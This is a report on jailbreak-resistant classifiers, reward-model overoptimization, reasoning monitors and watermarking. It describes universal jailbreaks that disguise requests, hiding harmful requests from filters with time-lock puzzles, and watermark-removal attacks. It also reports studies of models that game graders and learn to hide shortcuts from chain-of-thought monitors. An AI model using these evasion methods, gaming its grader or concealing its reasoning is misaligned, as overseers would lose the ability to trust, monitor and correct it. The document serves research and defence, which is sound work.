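| Added computing cost | – | 23.7% |

These figures measure more than evasion, because an attack counts as successful only if the answer gets through and contains enough harmful detail. They also aren't comparable across the columns. For the practical version, the team kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training, whereas the outside testers' prompts succeeded only 16% of the time even on such a model. Many of those testers had changed the meaning of their questions so much to get past the filters that the answers were no longer dangerous.

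The 0.38% is 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which could be due to chance. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions, so people with a legitimate reason to ask about chemistry are the most affected.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

An average success rate is a poor measure of the threat from an attacker who can keep whatever works, so the team also invited 405 testers to break the prototype. It offered up to $15,000 for a *universal* jailbreak, one that works on nearly all questions in a field. The testers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them were active, and they spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

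None of the testers' 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the better reports exploited the automatic grader more than the filters, so the testers may have had less success than these results show.

Universal jailbreaks matter most because building a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs help with nearly all of them. If a process has ten steps and the attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer on each, which is about the best tester's rate, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes that independence, because whatever gets one answer through also gets the others through.

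To resist attacks, the prototype refused almost half of all traffic, which no company could accept in a product. In February 2025, Anthropic put a chemical weapons filter online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. The filter held for five days, but over the last two, four participants got detailed answers to all eight test questions, one of them using a universal jailbreak. The successful attacks mostly disguised what the user was asking for or what the model was answering.

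The 339 people who got past at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on the demonstration, similar to the effort that had failed against the prototype. Anthropic says the demonstration was easier than a real attack because the filter did not change all week and participants learned at once, from an automatic grader, whether an answer contained enough harmful detail. The same two conditions helped the radio spoofers.

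One apparent success against the prototype came from a programming error, not a failure of the classifier. The error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Even an accurate filter can't protect a system if the surrounding software doesn't act on its flags in time.

### A filter that sees the conversation

The original output filter evaluated only the model's answer. Some answers look harmless without the question, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of filters with a single *exchange classifier*, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run.

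To reduce compute, they used two stages. A lightweight classifier screens everything, and a more accurate one examines only what the first flags. The first stage can tolerate many false positives because its flags trigger a second check rather than a refusal.

In the final version the first stage is a *linear probe*, which uses numbers that the guarded model computes anyway while it writes. The probe multiplies each of these internal numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

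P(harmful) = σ(w · ψ + b)

where ψ is the list of internal numbers, w the weights, b a constant and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

The probe is hard to train because each label covers a whole exchange, and the first half of a harmful answer may be innocent. The team gave more weight in training to the parts the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger a block. If the probe flags an exchange, the second classifier scores it too, and the final score is weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch attacks that one alone would miss.

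Paid testers attacked each design. In the table, a "serious break" is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts | Serious breaks | Breaks that answered all eight | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, original design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
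| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost has clearly fallen. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final design adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. It also reports an 87% fall in refusals, but that is from the 2025 rate of 0.38%. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, refusals fell by a little under a third.

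The evidence for greater robustness is weaker, because the final design's figure depends on a single break. If that design were only as robust as the two-stage design without a probe, 198,000 independent attempts would still produce at most one break about half the time. Even at the original design's rate, that would happen 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs together, which had eight breaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the original rate. The comparison is still rough, since the forbidden questions, the rewards and the guarded model changed between tests.

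The testers were also not the strongest attackers available. They found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage design in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme did find some, with considerable effort and automated tools. The testers' failure to find one for the final design, in 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours, is therefore modest evidence that none exists.

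Anthropic argues that the probe is harder to fool because a user can manipulate what a model writes more easily than its internal state. This is plausible for users, who can't retrain the model, but it may not hold for a developer who trains a model against such a probe (see section 8).

### Can any filter cheaper than the model be safe?

Experiments can't rule out a better filter, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient filter works.

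Their proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a problem that is quick to set but slow to solve. The setter multiplies two large prime numbers to get n, picks a random number r, and asks for

r^(2^t) mod n,

which is the remainder after squaring r repeatedly, t times, and dividing by n. As far as cryptographers know, someone who has only n must do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The setter knows the two primes, which provide a shortcut to the answer.

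The first theorem concerns filters on prompts:

1. A malicious user encrypts a harmful request, with the puzzle's answer as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
2. A program that writes harmless prompts normally chooses among possible words at random. The user has these digits make the choices instead, so the result looks like any other harmless prompt.
3. The model, which someone has altered for this purpose, works out the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

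A filter that is much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell these prompts from harmless ones. The ideal detector in section 2 has unlimited computing power, so it could solve every puzzle and catch them. The theorem therefore limits real detectors even where the two distributions differ greatly, as does Arora and colleagues' result on small discriminators.

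Ball and colleagues consider it natural for a filter to use less compute than the model. If it used as much, the operator could use it in place of the model, and would also have to ask who checks the filter. Anthropic's filter fits this description, using about 1% of the model's compute.

The theorem about output filters is stronger in one way, because it covers even filters that use more computing power than the model. The altered model now sets the puzzle and hides a message in the wording of its answers. The puzzle is quick to set but can be too long for any practical filter to solve. To define which of these answers are harmful, the proof uses an imaginary judge who solves the puzzle and rates the hidden message. Ball and colleagues think of this judge as the outside world, where the consequences of an answer eventually appear. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly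 steering the company away from certain kinds of client.

Neither theorem shows that ordinary output filters fail. Both require a model that someone has rebuilt to hide or recover secret messages, and the user of a commercial service can't rebuild the model. The output theorem is also a poor model of a user who wants forbidden instructions. That user would receive innocent-looking text containing a puzzle, and couldn't solve the puzzle any faster than the filter unless the model also revealed the shortcut. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise.

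They concede that the altered model may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency network Ethereum through a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The warning is fair for anyone who distrusts the model itself, for instance because its supplier may have tampered with it, but it applies much less to a company that filters its own model to guard against its users.

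Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter outside the model's internals can make it safe, but they prove only that some models defeat such filters. Neither the conclusion nor the proofs cover filters that read the internals, such as the linear probe. In the first construction, the model has to decrypt the request before it can obey, so the request exists inside the model in readable form, where a probe might detect it.

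### What an operator can do that a receiver can't

An AI company usually knows which account sent a request, regardless of how its filter classifies the content. It can limit how many requests an account makes, investigate accounts that repeatedly set off the filter, and close them. A radio receiver can't ban a spoofer, because it still has to determine who sent the signal.

The testers' figures allow a rough estimate of how much closing accounts would help. The one serious break of Cunningham and colleagues' final design took 30 hours, or about 3,400 attempts at the testers' average pace. If the filter had blocked half of those attempts and the company had closed each account after 50 blocks, the attacker would have needed about 34 accounts, which would be a nuisance for an individual but a small expense for a criminal group. However, most testers found nothing, so a typical attacker would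 lose accounts for nothing.

Innocent users would rarely reach such a limit. If the filter refused 0.05% of harmless requests, a user would make 100,000 of them, on average, before the fiftieth block. But wrongful blocks aren't spread evenly across users, and a toxicologist could reach the limit through ordinary work. The company would therefore need someone to review an account before closing it.

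Limits also don't affect work that attackers do elsewhere. Attackers can practise on a stand-in model, as Carlini and Farid did with images, and one person who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with thousands of others. The company's main defence against shared attacks is to update the filter once it learns of them.

Nobody labels the fakes that get through (see Section 1). One solution is to pay testers to report them. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a continuing programme in which invited testers can report universal jailbreaks of the filters on Claude Opus 4. The company can then train on attacks that worked, and it doesn't have to tell attackers when the filter has changed.

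The operator can also keep the filter's design and scores secret, though attackers have often succeeded without knowing either. Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their paper for this reason, but they described the system's architecture to their testers, so their results don't depend on secrecy.

An operator that keeps whole conversations and can compare several from the same account also has the advantage of judging many items from one source. A request that looks innocent alone may look suspicious after 20 others on the same subject. As with social media posts, an attacker can weaken this advantage by spreading requests over many accounts.

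### Filters in late 2026

Anthropic had to update its filters in mid-2026, after a jailbreak technique prompted the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that Claude Fable 5 had returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies to an attack Anthropic already knew about when it updated the filter. Galat and Rizoiu's experience with text detectors suggests that a filter can stop a known attack almost completely and still miss a new one.

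Strict filters also interfered with legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August, Anthropic had cut blocked biology requests to Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false positives. The filter still blocked research with dangerous uses, such as some work in virology and toxicology.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the filters in place in November. Fable 5.2, the public version, blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead, Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. Organisations that pass a check can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser filters.

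Both measures reduce the harm done by false positives. A biologist whose harmless question sets off the filter still gets an answer, though a weaker one, so the company can set a lower threshold for blocking. The vetting programme makes the decision depend partly on who is asking, which gives attackers a reason to impersonate or break into a vetted organisation.

In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic rates the two models' safeguards as equally robust. The drop in blocks doesn't show whether they are, because blocks would also fall if the filter missed more attacks.

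Three weeks after that release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The six-week delay in CyberScoop's headline is separate and concerns the early training of the company's next model, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

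The filters could be as robust as before and still fall short of the standard for the next models, because each attack that gets through gives the attacker more when the model is more capable.

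## What happens when a model is trained against the classifier that judges it?

AI developers put their own models through much the same process that radio spoofers and people trying to get past output filters use to fool a classifier, though the developers don't intend to fool anything. They can't ask people to rate every answer a language model writes during training, so they collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model to predict those choices. This *reward model* gives any answer a score, and the developers train the language model to write answers that score higher.

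Training a language model against a fixed reward model amounts to training a GAN's generator while its discriminator stays frozen. As in an ordinary GAN, the generator can collapse onto a few outputs that pass. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used a judge's verdicts to train models to write stories. In one experiment, 94% of the stories opened with the same line at the point in training when a separate reference judge rated them highest.

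### How training finds the judge's mistakes

Developers usually train the language model by reinforcement learning, which makes answers with above-average scores more likely. An answer can score above average because it is better or because the classifier overrates it, and training reinforces both kinds of answer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separate two effects of this. The first comes from random error. Suppose that a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed. If an answer scores s points above average, its true quality is above average by

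s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

on average. If the two variances are equal, half of any improvement in the score is real. This effect makes training less productive than it looks, but true quality still rises whenever the score does.

The second effect can make quality fall. Suppose that longer answers were usually better in the judge's training data, so it gives longer answers higher scores. Training against the judge then produces answers much longer than any in that data, and the scores keep rising even though the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues mention seeing trained models write very long answers when a short one would have been better. Galat and Rizoiu also fooled text detectors with period prose that fell outside the range of the detectors' training data, but they had to search for a style that worked, whereas training against a judge finds such outputs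 automatically.

Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* reports that in February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was filling its answers with warnings and caveats. The model had learned to add them because they raised its score on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training before continuing.

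### How far a judge can be pushed

Measuring this effect requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and defined its scores as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked how the large one scored the results.

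They measured how far training had moved a language model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over answers y from the trained model.

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model writes y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model does. The KL is zero if the two models are identical. If every answer the trained model gives is ten times as probable as it was under the starting model, the KL is log 10, or about 2.3.

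With d as the square root of the KL, the change in true score under reinforcement learning closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The derivative is α − β log d − β, which is zero at

d = exp(α/β − 1).

The true score peaks there, at βd above its starting value. It returns to its starting value at exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. The table shows an example with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration.

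| Distance d | KL | Change in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.60 |
| 3 | 9 | +1.14 |
| 7.4 | 55 | +1.48 (peak) |
| 12 | 144 | +1.24 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |
| 25 | 625 | −1.09 |

The score from the judge used in training keeps rising throughout, roughly in proportion to d at larger distances, so a developer who watches only that score can't tell that the peak has passed.

Larger judges had a smaller β and almost the same α. In the example, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from d = 7.4 to d = 20.1 and doubles the gain at the peak. Adding a KL penalty to the reward, a common precaution, worked no better than stopping early. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger model didn't exploit the judge's errors any sooner.

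Developers can also optimise without training by having the model write n answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. The KL is then log n − (n − 1)/n, and the formula becomes d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then found that it still held at n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to existing data.

The experiment used a model as its ground truth, so it leaves out the errors human raters make. Raters sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, and a judge that predicted their choices perfectly would reward such answers too.

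### What later studies changed

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits these methods, so overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model. A parabola in d fitted these results about equally well, so the logarithm in the formula is less certain than the rise and fall.

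Gao and colleagues saw that more preference data helped but found no clear rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the developer learns about quality only from M comparisons between pairs of answers. The true gain is then at most

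σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and even the best of those is only a few standard deviations above average. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can raise the judge's score but not the ceiling on true quality.

More data raises that ceiling very slowly. With p = 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow 5.4σ. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth and judges trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew in line with √log M, but log M fitted almost as well. The tests involved choosing among answers from a fixed model, so they don't show whether the rule holds when the language model itself is trained.

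Raychev and colleagues found that a more accurate judge is not always a better one to train against. They compared story judges that gave only a verdict with judges that wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often at every size, but models trained against the verdict-only judges got higher ratings from the reference judge in seven of eight matched comparisons, five of them by a clear margin. In a separate test, training against a partly trained reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better story-writing model than training against a later version with 82.3%.

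The accuracy test used stories that people had written, but during training the judge evaluated stories from a model that kept changing in response to the judge's verdicts. Tests of detectors on ordinary fakes can mislead for the same reason. But the advantage of verdict-only judges may be an artefact. The reference judge also gave only verdicts, and when a different judge compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the model trained with a verdict-only judge 42 times. The judges that reasoned also learned by a different method from the verdict-only judges, so the reasoning may not have caused the difference.

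### Judging what a model writes in its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use a second model to check it for signs of cheating, such as a plan to pass a programming test without solving the problem. *CoT Monitoring*, which describes OpenAI's experiments with this method, reports that it can catch far more cheating than checking only the model's actions and answers. Developers may be tempted to include the check's result in the training reward. In the same experiments, doing so could produce more capable and better-behaved models, as long as the optimisation was light.

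*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon that describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

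If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would still have recorded a large improvement.

A model can respond to such pressure by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and the second option loses less reward if shortcuts still earn it. Suspicious words stayed about as frequent in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, so the pressure probably caused the drop in the other run. One small run can't show how strong the effect would be in a frontier model.

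Reasoning can become misleading even when no judge reads it. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers added a KL penalty to the reward. The model still learned to cheat, but its reasoning now described solving the problem properly. The penalty may have favoured this reasoning because the starting model would have been likely to write it.

The linear probe in Anthropic's output filter (see section 7) could have a similar weakness if a developer used it in training. Training changes how a model represents a harmful answer internally, which a user can't do. A penalty based on the probe could therefore teach the model to represent the same content in a way that the probe misses.

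### Models that learn what the grader rewards

The models in Gao and colleagues' experiments found errors in one particular judge. A more capable model could learn the more general strategy of working out what any judge rewards and then doing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the judge rewards the intended behaviour.

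To tell them apart, the team changed what a model believed about its *grader*, the automated judge that scores its work:

1. They made two copies of the model and trained each on invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set implied the reverse.
2. They gave both copies a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.
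3. They compared how often each copy broke the promise. The larger the difference, the more the model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader rewards.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run meant only to improve capability, with no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
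|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the model also became more likely to follow the grader over users or developers during training, although the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents set users against developers without involving the grader. The team also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A version trained to cheat shifted its behaviour by an average of 86 points towards the grader's supposed preference, compared with 33 for the original.

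These results may not carry over to released models, which do get safety training. But Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as developers do more reinforcement learning, because this behavior earns high scores across many tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait like this more common.

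Anthropic found a similar dependence on grading in a version of Claude that it deliberately trained on tasks with flawed graders, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. The model cheated freely on graded tasks but, like ordinary Claude, still refused to help with a terrorist plot. Anthropic could get it to comply by stating in the prompt that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

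### Training the judge as well

One remedy is to unfreeze the discriminator. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a judge of school mathematics together with the model it judges. The judge, or *verifier*, is a small language model that estimates whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the *prover*, writes the solutions. Each round has two steps:

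1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains against the new verifier in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones.

In the theory behind this, the verifier commits to a rule and the prover then responds as well as it can, so the attacker moves last, as it should in a fair test. Kirchner and colleagues proved that this game has a stable solution exactly when some verifier accepts every helpful solution and rejects every incorrect one. The proof allows the prover to be any function, and training real networks is not guaranteed to find that solution.

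The verifier became harder to fool over the training rounds, including by kinds of attack it hadn't been trained on. People checking solutions under time pressure judged the helpful prover's work more accurately in later rounds, even though the prover had trained with the small verifier and not with people. They judged the sneaky prover's work less accurately, so the method also produced a model better at passing off wrong solutions as correct.

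A prover trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than the helpful prover, but people found its solutions hard to check. The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check, and its accuracy was between that of the prover trained only for correctness and that of the starting model.

The method also requires a way to tell which answers are right. Software could check this for these problems, but nobody has such a check for most of the tasks that developers use reward models for, such as judging an essay. Kirchner and colleagues left training without known answers to future work. They tested the verifier only against provers of the same family that had undergone limited optimisation. The text detector RADAR, also trained jointly with an attacker, failed on a new kind of text (see section 6).

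Developers can also periodically replace the judge with one trained on fresh human ratings of the model's current answers. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, each with a new judge, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. In the example above, a single judge yields 1.24 at a distance of 12, while four judges, each used for a distance of 3, would yield 4 × 1.14, or 4.56. These figures come from the formula, not an experiment, and assume that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up.

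A weak judge can also be more useful if the model first learns from examples. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* reports experiments in which reinforcement learning against a judge weaker than the model raised the reward but almost never improved accuracy. When the researchers first trained the model to imitate the weak judge's answers, reinforcement learning did improve accuracy, because the model was already attempting correct answers that the judge could reward.

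### Judges kept out of training

Once a model has been trained against a classifier, that classifier's score is weak evidence of quality, because training has selected outputs that the classifier overrates. A classifier that wasn't used in training gives better evidence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a simple way to get one, which is to split the human ratings in half and train a separate classifier on each half, then use one to train the model and the other to test it.

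How much a second judge helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the training judge. Suppose true quality and each judge's error all have a variance of 1, and an answer scores 4 points above average with the training judge. On average, 2 of those points are quality and 2 are error. A second judge with unrelated errors would, on average, score the answer 2 points above average, which matches its quality. If the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second judge's score would average 3 points above average, which is 1 point too high.

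Judges trained on ratings from the same people will share any mistake that most of those people make. Judges built from the same starting model may share other mistakes. Generators that learned to evade one text detector often evaded others they had never trained against, so a new judge can still be easy for a model to fool.

A held-out judge also becomes less informative each time developers use it to choose between models. Suppose a team trains 100 equally good versions of a model and releases the one that the held-out judge rates highest. If the judge's error varies randomly between versions with a standard deviation of s, the winner's rating will be too high by about 2.5s on average, or about 1.5s with ten versions. This is like keeping the best of n answers, but with whole models. It optimizes against the judge much less than reinforcement learning does, but the effect accumulates if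 the team also adjusts its data and methods after every rating.

Raychev and colleagues' reference judge had lost some of its independence in this way. It was not used to train the story writers directly, but the judges that were had learned from its labels. The team also checked the results with another judge, using each model's stories from the point in training where the reference judge rated them highest. That could help explain why the other judge found so little difference.

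For this reason, Google avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to its safety report, quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. But it does use what the monitors find to fix flaws in its training tasks, so their verdicts still influence which behaviour the next model learns. thezvi suggests that this kind of indirect pressure may be one reason models' reasoning is getting harder to monitor.

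Outside tests can also serve as held-out judges. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a new benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. The cheating rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, and above 10% for several other companies' models.

Low rates are reassuring if the models behave the same way outside the test. Keeping a judge out of training prevents a model from learning that judge's particular errors, but a reward-seeking model can still guess during the test what the judge rewards. Højmark and colleagues give examples from tests whose prompts stated the grader's preference. Some models recognised the setup as a test, and one reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

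## When do keys, signatures and proofs do better than a classifier?

A classifier relies on traces that a generator leaves by accident, and a generator can learn to remove or copy them. A cryptographic check relies instead on a mark made with a key, which is a long secret number. A forger can know exactly how the check works and still not have the key.

A cryptographic mark helps more when it is on genuine items than when it is on generated ones. If an AI company marks its generator's outputs, a forger only has to destroy the mark to pass one off as genuine. But when a camera or a radio marks genuine items, the forger has to produce a valid mark, which is practically impossible without the key. Some outputs, such as mathematical proofs, need no mark because anyone can check them directly.

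### Hiding a mark in the choice of words

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that a generator adds to its outputs. Tewari compares watermark detection with ordinary detection by writing both as statistical tests. An ordinary detector relies on the difference between the genuine distribution p and the generator's distribution q, and that difference can shrink as generators improve. With a watermark, the company running the generator uses a key to shift q. Someone with the key can measure this shift, which doesn't shrink as the generator improves.

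In some watermarking designs, the outputs averaged over all possible keys have the same distribution as unmarked ones. The company, which has the key, can then be almost certain that a text is marked, but someone without the key can't tell from a single text.

One simple design for text, called KGW, works like this:

1. Before the model chooses a token, a function of the key and the preceding token splits the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens.
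2. The model makes the green tokens somewhat more probable and then draws a token as usual.
3. The detector, which also has the key, recreates the splits and counts the green tokens.

Suppose that half of the vocabulary is green each time. A text of T tokens by someone who doesn't know the key should contain about T/2 green ones, with a standard deviation of √T/2. If the detector counts G, its score is

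z = (G − T/2) / (√T/2).

In a text of 200 tokens, chance alone would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the watermark raises the count to 140, the z-score is 5.7. About one in 130 million unmarked texts would reach that count.

This low false positive rate holds for almost any human writer because the splits are random and don't depend on the writer's style. With the text detectors in section 6, the false positive rate could vary with style.

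The score grows with the square root of the text's length, so short texts score lower. With the same share of green tokens, a text of 50 tokens scores 2.8. Editing also lowers the score, because a token keeps its signal only if both it and the token before it survive. If someone replaces a quarter of the 200 tokens at random, that happens 56% of the time, and the expected score falls from 5.7 to 3.2.

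### Removing a watermark

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under two assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark of this kind without lowering the output's quality. The attacker doesn't need the key, access to the detector or knowledge of which design the company uses.

The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether one answer to a prompt is at least as good as another, for instance by asking a language model. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and that many such changes in a row can produce a wide range of other good answers. The attack replaces a few words at a time, keeps each change only if the answer is no worse, and continues until the text is very different from the original.

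A long enough random walk among good answers will almost certainly end at one without the watermark, because a watermark with few false positives can cover only a small share of all good answers. The meaning may change along the way, but a student who wants to hide an essay's origin only needs another essay that would get the same grade.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on news articles that a small language model, Llama 2 7B, had completed using three watermark designs. GPT-4 compared the altered texts with the originals on a scale from −1 (strongly prefers the original) to 1 (strongly prefers the altered text).

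| Design | Average score before | Average score after | GPT-4's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.08 |
| EXP | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.07 |

The average score fell below 1.645, a lenient threshold that gives a false positive rate of 5%. For KGW, the average was only just below it, so the detector may still have flagged many of the texts. GPT-4 was a held-out judge, but its ratings cover only the texts on which the attack succeeded.

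The assumptions suit an essay on a general topic better than a picture of a particular event, because most changes to the picture would defeat the forger's purpose. If a prompt has only one good answer, the random walk can't reach another, but such an answer can't carry a watermark anyway. Zhang and colleagues expect more capable models to help the attacker, partly because they will judge quality better. A capable model could also follow instructions about an answer's form that are so detailed they leave no room for a watermark.

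The theorem concerns *strong* watermarks, which no attacker with realistic computing power could remove without clearly damaging the output. A *weak* watermark resists only certain changes, such as light editing. Zhang and colleagues think weak watermarks are still useful for keeping machine text out of training data and for making cheating less convenient.

### SynthID and textGrain

The most widely used watermark is probably SynthID, a family of designs by Google DeepMind for images, video, audio and text. The mark is meant to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots (Rijo, *Explaining SynthID*, 2026). Google has put it on more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio, according to InfoCom's *Η Google καθιστά προσβάσιμο το εργαλείο επαλήθευσης περιεχομένου με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao use it too, and Apple plans to.

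Google opened its SynthID detector to the public on 7 October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, including a forger, can upload a picture, video or sound recording and learn within seconds whether it carries the SynthID watermark. Brendel and colleagues' attack on image classifiers needed only yes-or-no answers, so Google would have to limit or monitor repeated uploads to keep forgers from using the detector to test their edits.

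A positive result is strong evidence that one of these companies' tools made or altered the file. But UNIAN's *Google випустила новий інструмент для виявлення ШІ-контенту* reports Google's warning that a missing watermark doesn't show that a person made something, since many generators don't use SynthID.

Text is harder to watermark than images because a few hundred words offer far fewer choices than a picture's pixels. In October 2026, OpenAI announced textGrain, a watermark for ChatGPT's text. *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules* (Desmarais) reports how often the detector finds the mark at a 1% false positive rate.

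| Text | Marks detected |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | about 80% |
| 400 tokens, unedited | about 95% |
| 400 tokens, unedited (separate test) | 92% |
| Same test, 10% of words replaced with synonyms | 66% |
| Same test, up to 25% of words replaced | 17% |

These results did not require training a generator or judging the text's quality. Each choice of token depends on several earlier ones, so one new word can disrupt the watermark in several places. Detection is also much less reliable for mathematics and recipes, which leave little choice of words, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch*.

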